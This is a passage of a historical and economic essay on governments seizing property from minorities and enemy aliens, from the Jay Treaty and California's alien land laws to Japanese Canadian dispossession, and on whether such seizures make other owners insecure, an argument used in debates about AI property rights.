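Idi Amin's expulsion order applied, at least on paper, only to Asians who were not Ugandan citizens. Every country distinguishes citizens from resident aliens and could use the distinction to take the aliens' property. Few have done so in peacetime, partly because the aliens' home government can protest on their behalf or retaliate against foreigners on its own territory. Once the two countries are at war, protests have little effect, and each government looks for enemy property it can use.

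### Land, debts and the Jay Treaty

English common law let a foreigner from a friendly country own goods and money and sue for debts. It restricted foreigners' ownership of land because landholders owed allegiance to the king and a foreigner owed it to someone else. An alien could buy a farm and defend his title to it against everyone except the Crown. If officials held an inquest and found that the owner was an alien, the Crown could take the land. Aliens could not inherit land or leave it to their heirs.

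American independence turned many landowners into aliens. In the Jay Treaty of 1794, Britain and the United States agreed that British subjects who held American land, and Americans who held British land, could keep it, sell it or leave it to anyone they liked. Both governments also promised never to confiscate, in wartime, private debts owed to the other's people, or those people's bank deposits and public bonds. The negotiators called it "unjust and impolitic" to destroy such obligations because of a quarrel between nations.

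The Supreme Court protected British owners even during the War of 1812. In 1813 it ruled that the treaty protected land in Virginia that a British subject had inherited from Lord Fairfax and that the state had granted to someone else. In 1814 it ruled that officials could not confiscate British timber in Massachusetts, because Congress had declared war but had not passed a law authorizing confiscation.

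Both countries expected to trade and lend again after any war, so the promise was valuable to each. In the nineteenth century many American states let aliens own land on much the same terms as citizens, and Britain did so in 1870. The British government kept up its payments on a Russian loan even while it was fighting Russia in the Crimean War.

### California's alien land laws

Until 1952, federal law kept most Asian immigrants from becoming citizens, so Japanese farmers could live in California for forty years and remain aliens. In 1913 the state barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland and limited their farm leases to three years. The phrase applied almost entirely to Asians but did not name them.

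A 1911 treaty gave Japanese residents the right to own houses and shops and to lease land for homes and businesses. It did not mention farms, so the California legislature took up a bill restricting their rights to farmland. Japan protested, and President Woodrow Wilson sent his secretary of state to Sacramento to ask for a delay, but the bill passed. The California politicians who supported it could expect to win votes, while the federal government would have to deal with an offended Japan.

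Japanese farmers found ways around the law. Their American-born children were citizens, so some parents bought land in a child's name and managed it as guardians. Others leased land and renewed the lease every three years, or set up companies. In 1920 voters approved a stricter law by about three to one. It banned farm leases to ineligible aliens and barred them from acting as guardians of their children's farmland. If an ineligible alien paid for land and put it in someone else's name, courts were to presume that the purpose was to evade the law.

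California's supreme court struck down the ban on guardians in 1922, but the next year the US Supreme Court upheld the restrictions on ownership and leases. By one widely quoted count, the farmland that Japanese immigrants owned in California fell from about 75,000 acres in 1920 to 42,000 in 1925, and the land they leased fell from 192,000 to 76,000. Many immigrants kept farming under informal deals, because white landowners wanted skilled tenants. But a farmer with an illegal lease could not go to court if the landowner told him to leave.

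Kajiro Oyama, a Japanese immigrant, bought eight acres near San Diego in the name of his son Fred, an American citizen. In 1944, while the government was keeping the family away from the coast, California sued to take the land. The Supreme Court ruled for the Oyamas in 1948. It reasoned that other citizens could accept land from their parents without suspicion, and that the state had treated Fred differently because his parents were Japanese. The ruling protected Fred's rights but left in place the rule barring his father from owning a farm.

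Sei Fujii, a newspaper publisher with an American law degree, bought a lot in Los Angeles in 1948 to challenge that rule. In 1952 California's supreme court ruled four to three that the alien land law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The same year Congress opened citizenship to immigrants of every race, and in 1956 California's voters repealed the law.

### Florida and Texas today

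Florida's constitution still allowed alien land laws until voters removed the clause in 2018. In 2023 the state passed Senate Bill 264, which the ACLU of Florida's *Shen v. Simpson* compares to the old alien land laws. Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law* counts at least 29 states with some restriction on foreign ownership. Texas adopted its own restriction, Senate Bill 17, in 2025.

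The table sets out the main rules. It draws on the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2025) and, for Texas, partly on a summary by the law firm Duane Morris (2025).

| | Florida, SB 264 | Texas, SB 17 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 1, 2023 | September 1, 2025 |
| Main group barred from buying | People domiciled in China | People domiciled in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and companies and governments from those countries |
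| Exempt | US citizens and permanent residents | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Property covered | All real estate | Most real estate, including homes, farms and mines, and leases of a year or more |
| Exception for a home | One home on up to two acres, more than five miles from a military base, for people with asylum or a non-tourist visa | One main home for people with a valid visa |
| Property already owned | Owners can keep it but must register it | Owners can keep it |

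Florida also restricts many people from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, mainly when they want to buy farmland or property near military bases and critical infrastructure. Buyers of every nationality must swear that their purchase complies with the law, and violations are crimes.

These laws stop people from acquiring property but do not expropriate what they already own, though Florida's register would make a later seizure cheaper.

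Whether Florida's purchase ban applies to a buyer depends largely on where the buyer is domiciled. In Florida, people are domiciled where they live and intend to stay indefinitely, even if their visa is temporary. Yifan Shen, a Chinese citizen with a work visa, had lived in Florida since 2019 and signed a contract for a house in Orlando in April 2023. She and three other Chinese citizens sued to block the law. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the purchase ban did not apply to her because she was domiciled in Florida and had acquired an interest in the house before the law took effect. The court found that none of the plaintiffs had standing (the right to bring a case) to challenge the ban.

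The court did consider the registration and affidavit rules and refused to block them. It also rejected the argument that racism motivated the law. The Star's *US appeals court says Florida can ban Chinese citizens from property purchases* (2025) quotes Judge Robert Luck's finding that the law was motivated by "national, individual, land and food security concerns". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2024) reported that in February 2024 other judges of the same court had temporarily protected two of the plaintiffs because they thought federal law on foreign investment probably overrode Florida's. The plaintiffs dropped the case after the 2025 ruling.

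Although the plaintiffs lost, the ACLU, which represented them, points out that the court confirmed that three of them could buy property. The ban is therefore narrower than its opponents had feared. But domicile depends on a person's intentions, which sellers and agents cannot easily check, so some may prefer to turn away Chinese buyers.

In the main Texas case, Peng Wang, a Chinese citizen living in Texas, challenged SB 17 before it took effect. The trial court reasoned that he was not domiciled in China because he lived in Texas and had said he intended to stay, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legal Battle Looms Over Texas Property Restrictions*. In December 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not affect him (Marfa Public Radio, 2025), so the court did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

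In a second suit, a judge dismissed two plaintiffs because they did not live in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Survives Another Challenge* (2025). He postponed a decision on the third, a student. If other judges follow both approaches, it will be hard to find anyone who can challenge the law, because it will not apply to people who have settled in Texas, and people who live abroad may be unable to sue. Both states' laws were still in force after these rulings, and neither appeals court had decided whether a state may ban such purchases.

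### How the First World War ended a century of restraint

Governments occasionally expelled enemy aliens and seized their property during nineteenth-century wars, but these measures affected few people. By 1914 far more people lived and invested abroad. Conscription had also spread, so any young German in Paris was a potential enemy soldier. By the end of September 1914, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Britain, France, Russia and Germany had begun acting against enemy trade and property.

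Governments in the First World War appointed custodians, officials who hold the property of absent, interned or enemy owners. Caglioti's *Property Rights in Time of War* compares Britain, Germany and France and finds that custodians first took control of enemy citizens' houses, firms, shares and personal belongings, then sold them to citizens of their own country. She connects these sales with economic nationalism, the wish for a country's businesses to be owned by its own people. In her account, the war replaced the liberal belief that private property was inviolable with the view that a sovereign state could dispose of it.

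The accounting rule for seizures helps explain why governments abandoned the old restraint. Countries at war have already stopped trading with each other, so they lose little further trade by seizing property (D). The main remaining deterrent is retaliation. If a government can seize enemy property worth 100 while its own citizens have property worth 40 in the enemy's country, and each side takes everything, the first country has a net gain of 60. If it also wins the war and makes the loser pay for the 40, its net gain rises to 100.

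Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, and President Wilson appointed A. Mitchell Palmer as Alien Property Custodian. The act defined an enemy mainly by residence. A German who lived in Chicago could usually keep his shop unless the government interned him. Lilly Busch, an American brewer's widow stranded in Germany by the war, temporarily lost control of her fortune.

Palmer was at first supposed to hold enemy property much like a trustee. In March 1918 Congress let him sell it. He auctioned the American business of the drug company Bayer for $5.3 million, and only Americans could bid. His office eventually managed more than 30,000 trusts worth about $500 million. Palmer described the office's duty as the "complete eradication" of German enterprises and their conversion to an American character.

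In *The Trading with the Enemy Acts in the age of expropriation, 1914–49* (2020), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the British act of 1914 and the American one of 1917 made dispossession effective and profitable for liberal states. The acts also became models for governments in Latin America, Asia and Africa. A custodian could take over a factory by sending a few letters to its bank and managers, and the transfer looked like ordinary administration.

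Articles 297 and 298 of the Treaty of Versailles made the losses permanent. They confirmed the wartime seizures and allowed the Allies to keep and sell German private property on their territory and use the proceeds to pay their own citizens' claims against Germany. *A Retrograde Tendency* (Mulder 2020) traces these rules back to the Allies' economic warfare. Germany promised to compensate the former owners but paid them only a small part, much of it in marks that were rapidly losing value. In effect, a German shopkeeper who had spent twenty years in London had to pay part of his government's debts. The United States did not ratify the treaty but secured the same rights separately, and in 1928 it agreed to return most of the German property it still held.

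### Canada's promise to Japanese Canadians

Canada's Custodian of Enemy Property dealt mainly with owners in enemy territory until early 1942, when the government decided to remove everyone of Japanese descent from the coast of British Columbia. The government had no evidence of sabotage. Of about 23,000 people of Japanese descent in the province, some 13,400 were Canadian by birth and 2,400 by naturalization, so 69 percent were not aliens but British subjects, the legal status that Canadians then had. The share may have been lower among property owners, because many of the Canadian-born were children.

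*Promises of Law* (Adams and Stanger-Ross, 2017) uses government files to reconstruct how officials came to promise to protect the owners' property. The first drafts of the removal order did not mention property. Austin Taylor, a mining magnate who was about to run the removal, noticed this and asked who would look after what people left behind. Order 1665 of March 4, 1942, put this property under the Custodian's control "as a protective measure only".

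John Read, the government lawyer who had written the first drafts, was appalled by the order. He considered the removal a military necessity but saw no security reason to take British subjects' property. "It takes the clothes off their backs," he wrote. Community leaders were worried too, and many people would not register their belongings. Taylor feared that if they stopped cooperating, the government would have to imprison them all, at much greater expense.

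So on March 27 the cabinet strengthened the promise. In Order 2483, it directed the Custodian to administer the property for the benefit of the owners and others with an interest in it, such as creditors, and to release it once doing so would not harm them. The order also described the removal as temporary, for the duration of the war. In April Taylor assured readers of *The New Canadian*, the community's newspaper, that "this is not confiscation". Relying on such assurances, many families handed over property they could have sold themselves.

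Some officials may have meant to break the promise from the start. British Columbia had been compiling a list of Japanese businesses since 1940. In September 1942, Glenn McPherson, the Custodian's deputy, asked Vancouver's leaders to put off their plans to acquire Japanese Canadians' property so as not to disrupt the removal, which was still under way. Adams and Stanger-Ross think the promise was partly sincere, because lawyers like Read argued for it in memos that the owners would never see. They are probably right about Read. But whether or not the promise was sincere, it persuaded owners to give officials a list of their property, and it put that property under the control of one office that could later sell it.

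### The order to sell

Several departments soon wanted the property sold, according to Sunahara's *The Politics of Racism*. Ian Mackenzie, a cabinet minister from Vancouver, had vowed that Japanese Canadians would never come back, and he was looking for cheap farms for returning soldiers. In June 1942 the government barred Japanese Canadian farmers from selling without its permission, supposedly to protect them from unfair buyers. This kept the farms available until the government's program for veterans was ready.

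Officials appraised 939 farms that summer. They used standards developed for drought-stricken Saskatchewan in the 1930s, ignored the crops in the ground, and counted buildings at 70 percent of their apparent value. The Department of Labour had another reason to favor sales. Interned families could live on the proceeds, which would save the government the cost of supporting them.

On January 19, 1943, Order 469 gave the Custodian power to sell without the owners' consent and declared that he was to be treated as having had it from the beginning. Henry Angus, an official in the Department of External Affairs, protested that the policy would "legalize acts of gross injustice and oppression". Hundreds of owners also wrote letters, many reminding the government of its promise. The Custodian's office replied that cash was better for them than property that was losing value. But nearly all the city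 properties were earning enough rent to cover their costs, and the farms were rising in price.

The veterans' program first offered $750,000 for 769 farms assessed for tax at more than $1.2 million. An advisory committee checked 17 of the farms and found them worth $15,000 more than the government's appraisals. It rejected the offer but soon indicated it would accept $850,000. Yasutaro Yamaga, its only Japanese Canadian member, resigned in protest. The sale went through in June at that price, about $1,100 a farm. The program also received $43,000 in net income from that year's crops, which reduced its real cost to about two-thirds of the assessed value. Assessments were usually below market prices.

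Elsewhere the Custodian invited sealed bids and put hundreds of properties on the market at once. In Greater Vancouver, the first round brought acceptable bids for only 173 of 471 parcels, although real estate prices were rising. Auctioneers sold furniture, sewing machines, tools and unopened trunks, some for two dollars each. Some buyers found silver or kimonos inside and took them to the internment camps to sell.

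According to Sunahara, property that the Custodian's office had valued at about $11.5 million brought in a total of $5.37 million, or 47 percent of that value. A later inquiry by the Government of Canada gives $2.59 million for 7,086 parcels of land and goods, so the two totals evidently do not cover the same things. Henry Bird, the judge who led the inquiry, found that some sales had brought less than fair market value but praised the Custodian's staff for their regard for the owners' interests. The government eventually agreed to pay about $1.2 million to 1,300 people, according to Time.

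The owners could not freely use even the money from the sales. The Custodian paid no interest on it and let a family in the camps withdraw at most $100 a month. People with money on deposit could not get jobs in the camps. A family that received $1,400 for its house and drew $50 a month would have nothing left after 28 months. Those who moved east of the Rocky Mountains could withdraw all their money, but they needed a permit to buy land there, and the justice minister rarely granted one.

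The Custodian treated some owners differently. Miles Acheson owned about 106 acres on Salt Spring Island, off the coast of British Columbia, and had spent the war in China. This made the Achesons "technical" enemies, but according to the Salt Spring Archives, the Custodian gave their land back after the war. The Custodian did not return the land of their Japanese Canadian neighbors, who had been living on the island.

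### *Nakashima v. Canada*

Owners in the camps pooled small contributions to hire a lawyer, J. Arthur MacLennan. He chose plaintiffs with different legal statuses so that the case would cover everyone: Eikichi Nakashima, a naturalized citizen; Tadao Wakabayashi, a Canadian by birth; and the Tanaka brothers, Japanese nationals. They needed the government's permission to sue it, which took until October 1943, and the sales continued in the meantime.

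At the hearing in May 1944, MacLennan argued that the first two orders had made the Custodian a trustee, who could sell only when selling benefited the owner. He also argued that the cabinet's emergency powers covered measures needed for the war, and that selling people's houses "does not add one iota" to winning it. Frederick Varcoe, the deputy minister of justice, replied that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong party, because the Custodian was not a servant of the Crown. He added that even a trustee could sell, since buyers would pay more if they knew that the area would be "a white man's property".

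The judge, Joseph Thorson, had been in the cabinet that ordered the removal. He took more than three years to decide. In August 1947 he accepted Varcoe's argument that the Custodian was not a servant of the Crown, dismissed the case, and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the government's costs. He never decided whether the Custodian had been a trustee, but he wrote that courts could not question the cabinet's judgment of what the war required. By the time he ruled, the Custodian had sold almost everything except the plaintiffs' own properties.

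Varcoe did not apply his argument consistently. In 1945 the Custodian asked the army to pay for damage that soldiers had done to a Japanese language school in Vancouver. Varcoe replied that the Custodian and the army were both arms of the Crown, so neither could owe the other anything. When McPherson pointed out the contradiction, Varcoe answered that the contexts were different.

The owners might have failed even if they had sued the Custodian directly, since they would have needed his consent to do so. Thorson could at least have stopped the sales until he ruled. His delay did as much harm as his decision, because a ruling for the owners in 1947 could not easily have undone thousands of sales.

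### Japanese Americans, and enemies by inheritance

The United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from its West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them citizens. Owners kept their titles because the government did not order a general sale of their property, but many had only days to sell, rent or store what they had. Neighbors and dealers bought cars and refrigerators for a few dollars, thieves emptied warehouses, and some families lost farms because they could not keep up the mortgage or taxes. A few owners had better luck. Bob Fletcher, a farm inspector near Sacramento, quit his job to run three families' farms, paid their bills, and saved half the profits for them. A federal commission estimated in 1983 that Japanese Americans had lost between $41 million and $206 million in property, in 1945 dollars. The range is wide because few records survived. Owners who still had a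 house or farm could go back to it from January 1945. Canada kept Japanese Canadians away from the coast until 1949, and by then most had nothing there to return to.

India and Pakistan seized property belonging to each other's citizens during their war of 1965. The next year they agreed to discuss returning it, but Pakistan later sold most of what it held. India passed a law in 1968 that kept such property under a custodian. Much of the property in India had belonged to people who moved to Pakistan after the partition of 1947 and left relatives behind. The Raja of Mahmudabad, who owned palaces and commercial buildings in northern India, became a Pakistani citizen in 1957, but his son stayed Indian. After about thirty years of litigation, India's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the son was entitled to the property because an Indian citizen could not be an enemy under the 1968 law. In 2017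 Parliament changed the definition of an enemy to include heirs who are Indian citizens, made the change retroactive to 1968, and barred ordinary civil courts from hearing disputes over such property. The custodian now holds more than 12,000 properties.

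## Whether taking from one group made other owners insecure

When India's Parliament widened the definition of an enemy in 2017, it took property from Indian citizens who had done nothing except inherit it. Other owners might have concluded that a later Parliament could define them as enemies too. This insecurity is the term I in the accounting rule for seizures. The precedent effect consists of this insecurity and the restraint it places on the taker.

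If taking from one group makes other owners feel much less secure, robbing even the most helpless owners is self-defeating. Some writers who expect AIs to respect human property rely heavily on this argument. It rests largely on claims about how human owners react, which can be tested against past expropriations.

### Why nobody robs Alaska

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, describes law as a promise by a very large group to take the victim's side whenever the strong try to rob the weak. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to win over a majority in secret. The people he approaches risk punishment if they join him or fail to report him, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. If the plot succeeds, everyone learns that such plots can work, so the next one is easier to organize, and its victims may include people who joined the first.

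In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not expropriate Alaska. The state's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main deterrent is economic. If Alaskans lost their property, everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work or invest.

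A rough calculation supports him. $1 trillion divided among all other Americans is about $3,000 each. Household wealth in the United States averages roughly $500,000 a person. Someone with that much would lose on average from the seizure if it raised their chance of losing everything by more than 0.6 percentage points.

Similar arithmetic applies to any small minority that is about as rich as its neighbors. If the minority is 1 percent of the population, robbing it brings everyone else about 1 percent of an average fortune each, and an added 1 percent risk of losing everything cancels that gain. Ritschl estimates that German Jews were such a minority, yet a great many Germans helped to rob them. Most of those Germans must have seen almost no added risk to themselves. The gains were also very uneven. Buyers such as Paul Rode in Hamburg made large profits, while any general insecurity would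 have affected the whole country.

Grace foresaw the first of these problems, warning that a clear dividing line lets people treat the robbery of one group as a special case, so nobody outside that group expects to be next. The line also makes the robbery easier to organize, because people on the same side of it expect one another to join in. She also noted that the safety of left-handed people proves little about law, since most people would not want to rob them anyway. Hated minorities, criminals and certain foreigners make a better test. Grace guessed that even they usually fare much better than they would without law, but said she had not looked into it closely.

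Daniel Filan raised a related objection when he interviewed Assadi on the podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). He said that Alaskans would put up some fight and that he could easily see himself in an Alaskan's position. Few settlers in Georgia saw themselves in the Cherokee's position.

The federal government has taken property from some Alaskans without paying, although the Constitution's Takings Clause requires compensation when the government takes private property. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, a law review article, argues that the clause was designed partly to help people recognize such seizures and unite against them, and that the property it protected included slaves. In 1951 the government sold timber from land in southeastern Alaska that the Tee-Hit-Ton, a group of Tlingit people, had long occupied. The Supreme Court ruled in 1955 that the government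 owed them nothing under the clause because Congress had never recognized their ownership. Other Alaskans held their houses under a different kind of title, so they had no reason to fear for them.

### How a ruler keeps owners divided

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the defense of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can survive if one group resists him but not if all groups do, so each group's rights depend on whether the others will help defend them.

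Suppose a ruler governs townspeople and landowners and can take 3 from either group. Resistance costs each group 1 and works only if both take part. If he robs the townspeople, they would pay 1 to recover 3, but they need the landowners, who would pay 1 and recover nothing. The landowners will help only if they think that standing aside would give the ruler more than a one-in-three chance of taking 3 from them later. If he gives the landowners 1 of the 3 he took, they would lose that too by resisting, so the chance would have to be more than two in three.

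The landowners might believe that they will be next or that the ruler will stop at the townspeople, and either belief can sustain itself. People who disagree about what counts as a violation will not act together, so a written constitution can help by defining violations in advance.

Weingast applied the model to seventeenth-century England. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of town governments. The rival Tories supported him, and did not fear the same treatment enough to defend the Whigs. His brother James II then turned on the Tories, and in 1688 the two parties joined to bring in a new king. They drew up a list of things that no king could do.

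Assadi's own example has the same difficulty. Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines about not speaking out when the Nazis came for others, supported Hitler at first. He began to object when the regime went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. His experience is a good reason to defend other people's rights early, but also evidence that people often wait until the danger reaches someone close to them.

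*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, describes a ruler who can rob everyone. Suppose he takes 10 from each of two groups, and one proposes to overthrow him. He threatens to take 30 from that group and give part of the money to the other group if it stays loyal. Each group expects the other to accept, so neither makes the proposal. The ruler never has to pay the bribe, so a historian would find no record of it. The model implies that rulers can do this more easily if they have foreign aid or natural resource income to fund bribes.

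A group can also lose its protection because the ruler finds new supporters. Weingast, in *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, distinguishes supporters a government needs to survive from those it could do without. People who oppose the government usually pay for benefits that go to others. Supporters the government could do without are not much safer, because it can ignore their interests and still keep power.

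### Selective protection in Mexico

Under selective protection, a government keeps property secure for some groups while remaining free to take the property of others. If investors put money only where everyone's property was respected, such a country should attract little investment. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer 2003) studies Mexico from 1876 to 1929 and examines why its economy kept growing through civil wars, coups and foreign interventions.

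One answer is that an investor needs protection only for his own property. Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico for most of the period from 1876 to 1911, could not credibly promise to respect everyone's property rights. He could make a credible promise to a few favored owners by giving powerful people a share of those owners' profits. The government granted privileges to certain banks and manufacturers, and politicians sat on their boards. If Díaz had taken these companies' property, he would also have hurt people with the power to retaliate.

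Many other Mexicans had no such protection. Villages lost common land to large estates and survey companies, and the government deported thousands of Yaqui people from Sonora after taking much of their land. Investors continued to build railways and factories.

The revolution that began in 1910 is a harder test. Rival governments forced the banks to lend to them, and in 1916 Venustiano Carranza's government seized the banks' reserves. Banking took about a decade to recover. Yet oil production rose from about 13 million barrels in 1911 to more than 190 million in 1921. Each faction wanted the oil companies' taxes and could not easily run the wells itself. The textile mills recovered within a few years of the worst fighting.

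The seizure of the banks' money frightened bankers much more than it frightened oil companies. The oil figures may overstate companies' confidence, because some of the new wells were so productive that companies might have drilled them despite considerable fear. Selective protection also had drawbacks. The privileges that made favored owners secure kept out competitors. The protection also lasted only as long as the arrangement behind it, and in 1938 Cárdenas took the oil fields.

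### German firms after their Jewish managers left

An economy can suffer after an expropriation even if no other owner is afraid, because the country may lose people whose skills are hard to replace. To show that the taking made other owners insecure, a study has to find a change in how owners outside the targeted group behave, or in what buyers will pay for those owners' property.

*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) provides the best estimates of economic damage. It uses the names of senior managers at all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange in 1932. Jews, defined as people with at least one Jewish grandparent, held 15.8 percent of the positions. About a third of those positions had changed hands by the end of 1933, and by 1938 practically no Jewish managers remained.

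The study compares how share prices changed at firms that had employed Jewish managers and at firms that had not.

| Type of firm | Share price after the Nazis took power |
|---|---|
| Average firm that lost Jewish managers (22% of its managers) | About 10% lower than at firms with none, until at least 1943 |
| Lost experienced Jewish managers, but few with university degrees or ties to other firms | No fall |
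| Widely seen as "Jewish" | Fell after 1935 and recovered by 1943, under non-Jewish owners |
| No Jewish managers, but in the same region or industry as firms that lost some | No clear effect |

Dividends at the average affected firm fell by about 7.5 percent, and its return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points. Huber and colleagues estimate that the dismissals reduced the total value of the listed firms by 1.8 percent of Germany's gross national product. They found similar losses at firms the Nazi government favored, so government hostility toward the firms does not explain the losses well. The losses varied with the dismissed managers' skills, as one would expect if losing those skills caused the damage.

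These losses are weak evidence about whether other owners were afraid. The managers lost jobs rather than property they held title to, though many Jewish owners were losing their firms in the same years. The comparison also could not detect a fear of expropriation that affected all firms equally, because if it had cut every share price in Berlin by 5 percent, the gap between the two kinds of firm would have stayed the same.

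If investors had feared that the attack on Jews would spread, shares in neighboring firms should have lost value, but the study found no statistically significant effect. The recovery of the "Jewish" firms is stronger evidence, because investors apparently thought the same factories were safe again once non-Jews owned them. Wartime controls on share trading make prices from the early 1940s less reliable, so this evidence is only suggestive.

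### Were other German owners secure?

Research on German industry mostly finds that non-Jewish owners kept real control of their firms. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, conclude that companies had ample room to plan their own production and investment. When the state wanted a factory for the war effort, it usually offered companies a choice of contracts instead of ordering one to build it. In the mid-1930s the government sold its shares in several large banks and a steel company to private investors, who would hardly have bought them if they had expected another seizure.

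Hayes disputes this picture in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, describing a system of rationing that by 1938 covered everything a firm needed for production. An owner who cannot get steel or hire workers without official approval has lost much of what Barzel called the economic right, even if the legal title is secure. Schanetzky reports in *Big Steel and World War II* that historians still disagree about how free companies were, although many recent studies find no widespread attack on property rights.

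Some non-Jewish owners did lose their property. In 1933 the government forced Hugo Junkers, an aircraft manufacturer, to give up his patents and control of his companies. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped finance the Nazi Party, broke with Hitler over the war and fled in 1939, and the state confiscated his fortune. Mises Wire, a libertarian website, quotes Hitler telling Joseph Goebbels in 1942 that industrialists who refused to follow directives would have to lose their plants.

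Such threats gave owners a reason to obey, but they did not make ownership insecure for everyone. A manufacturer who cooperated could expect to keep his factory, while a Jewish owner could do nothing to make his property safe. What fear other owners had seems to have come from rearmament and the punishment of opponents, and there is little sign that the treatment of Jewish property caused it.

### Spain without the Moriscos

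In 1609 Philip III of Spain began to expel the Moriscos, descendants of Muslims whom earlier rulers had forced to become Christians. In the kingdom of Valencia they numbered about 130,000, nearly a third of the population. The crown let them take what they could carry, and their lords generally got the land they had farmed.

In *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, Chaney and Hornbeck followed the districts where Moriscos had lived. Total output fell, but output per person rose. For example, if a district of 1,000 people that produced 1,000 units of grain lost half its people and still produced 650 units, total output would fall by 35 percent, but output per person would rise by 30 percent because each remaining person would have more good land.

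According to Malthus's theory, higher incomes should have led to larger families until the advantage disappeared. In the former Morisco districts, this had not fully happened by 1786, almost two centuries later. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that cultural differences and institutions that extracted wealth from farmers may have slowed the population's recovery.

Whether Spain's economy suffered depends on the measure. A lord who lived on a share of the harvest lost income, while a settler who took over a good field might gain. Many lords had borrowed heavily from convents and town families. After the expulsion the Crown let the lords pay less interest, so these lenders lost money too, although they were outside the targeted group. The study does not measure whether Spanish Christians became afraid that the king would take their land.

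### Uganda after 1972

Uganda's economy collapsed in the years after Amin expelled the Asians. By the mid-1980s output per person was about 40 percent lower than in the early 1970s. Sugar production, which had depended on estates owned by two Asian families, fell almost to nothing. Huber and colleagues cite a BBC report that Asians had owned 90 percent of businesses and paid 90 percent of taxes. The tax figure is probably too high, because African farmers grew most of the coffee, which the government also taxed heavily. But the expulsion plainly removed much of the country's commercial skill.

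It is uncertain how much the expulsion contributed to Uganda's economic collapse. Amin's army also killed large numbers of Ugandans, world oil prices soared, and in 1979 Tanzania invaded and overthrew him. No study seems to have separated the effect of the expulsion from the effects of these other events.

The argument that taking from one group makes other owners insecure fits Uganda better than Germany. In December 1972, weeks after the deadline for Asians to leave, Amin took over British-owned companies and tea estates. Soldiers who had learned that they could seize an Asian's shop also robbed Ugandan Africans. Many farmers stopped growing crops for sale, though low official prices and inflation were reason enough to stop. Amin's followers had little security either, because he could take back what he had given them.

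### Settlers who bought the land

The land market shows no sign that the dispossession of indigenous nations made American settlers doubt their own deeds, even though their government had broken treaties it had ratified. Federal land sales rose from under 5 million acres in 1834 to about 20 million in 1836, while the government was removing the southeastern nations. Many buyers were bidding for land that had recently belonged to the Creek, Choctaw and Chickasaw.

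Easy credit and high cotton prices drove that boom, so it could have hidden moderate fear among owners. A proper test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare the prices of similar farms near to and far from each dispossession, before and after it. But settlers had good legal reason for confidence, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that indigenous nations held a lesser kind of title. That distinction protected settlers' titles from the same treatment.

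Assadi argues that Jackson's removal policy hurt Americans because other Native nations took later offers less seriously, which worsened the wars that followed. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that separates the effect of broken promises from the other causes of those wars. Even if he is right, the distrust spread among people who had good reason to think they were next. It could make seizing their land harder without giving any settler cause to worry about his farm.

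### War Communism in Russia

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took nearly everyone's property. Under their policy of War Communism, they nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi says in the AXRP interview that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60 percent of their people.

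These figures also reflect a world war, a civil war and a foreign blockade, which at times cut factories off from coal and oil. The effect of requisitioning on farmers is easier to see. Suppose a family needs 60 sacks of grain and can grow 100. If officials take everything above 60, the family has no reason to grow the other 40. In 1921 Lenin replaced requisitions with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. Farm output recovered over the next few years, though peace helped as well.

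War Communism is therefore good evidence that a general attack on property does great harm, but much weaker evidence about the effects of robbing a small group. Officials were already taking Russian peasants' own grain, so the peasants did not have to infer from somebody else's loss that theirs might be next. Assadi's argument depends on the damage arising even when the taker leaves most owners alone.

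The months before War Communism come closer to such a case. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished landlords' ownership of land. Most peasants welcomed the seizure, and they divided up the estates. By the following summer the new government was sending armed detachments to take the peasants' grain, and at the end of the 1920s it began forcing them to give up their land as well.

Whether other owners felt insecure probably depended on how a government defined the group it took from. From 1929 the Soviet government claimed to be acting only against "kulaks", or rich peasants, but local officials could apply the word to a neighbor with two cows. No peasant could be sure of staying outside that category, and many killed their animals rather than be counted as rich or surrender them to a collective farm. Other owners felt safer when the group was defined by religion or ancestry.

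In Turkey, the government still treated Muslim and non-Muslim owners differently a generation after the Armenian deportations. In November 1942 it imposed a wealth tax, and officials kept separate lists for Muslims and non-Muslims. Armenians, Greeks and Jews often had to pay several times as much as Muslims with similar wealth. Those who could not pay lost their shops and homes, and the government sent about 1,400 men, all non-Muslims, to labor camps. Most Muslim owners had little to fear from the lists, but officials kept another list for descendants of Jews who had converted to Islam in the seventeenth century, and generally charged them twice the Muslim rate.

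## Titles recognized or paid for long after they were lost

Turkey repealed its wealth tax in 1944 and wrote off the unpaid bills, but it did not return the shops and homes it had auctioned. Some other governments eventually gave property back or paid for it, though owners usually waited decades and many died first. Owners got their property back soonest where the people who had taken it lost power.

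### Germany and Uganda after the takers fell

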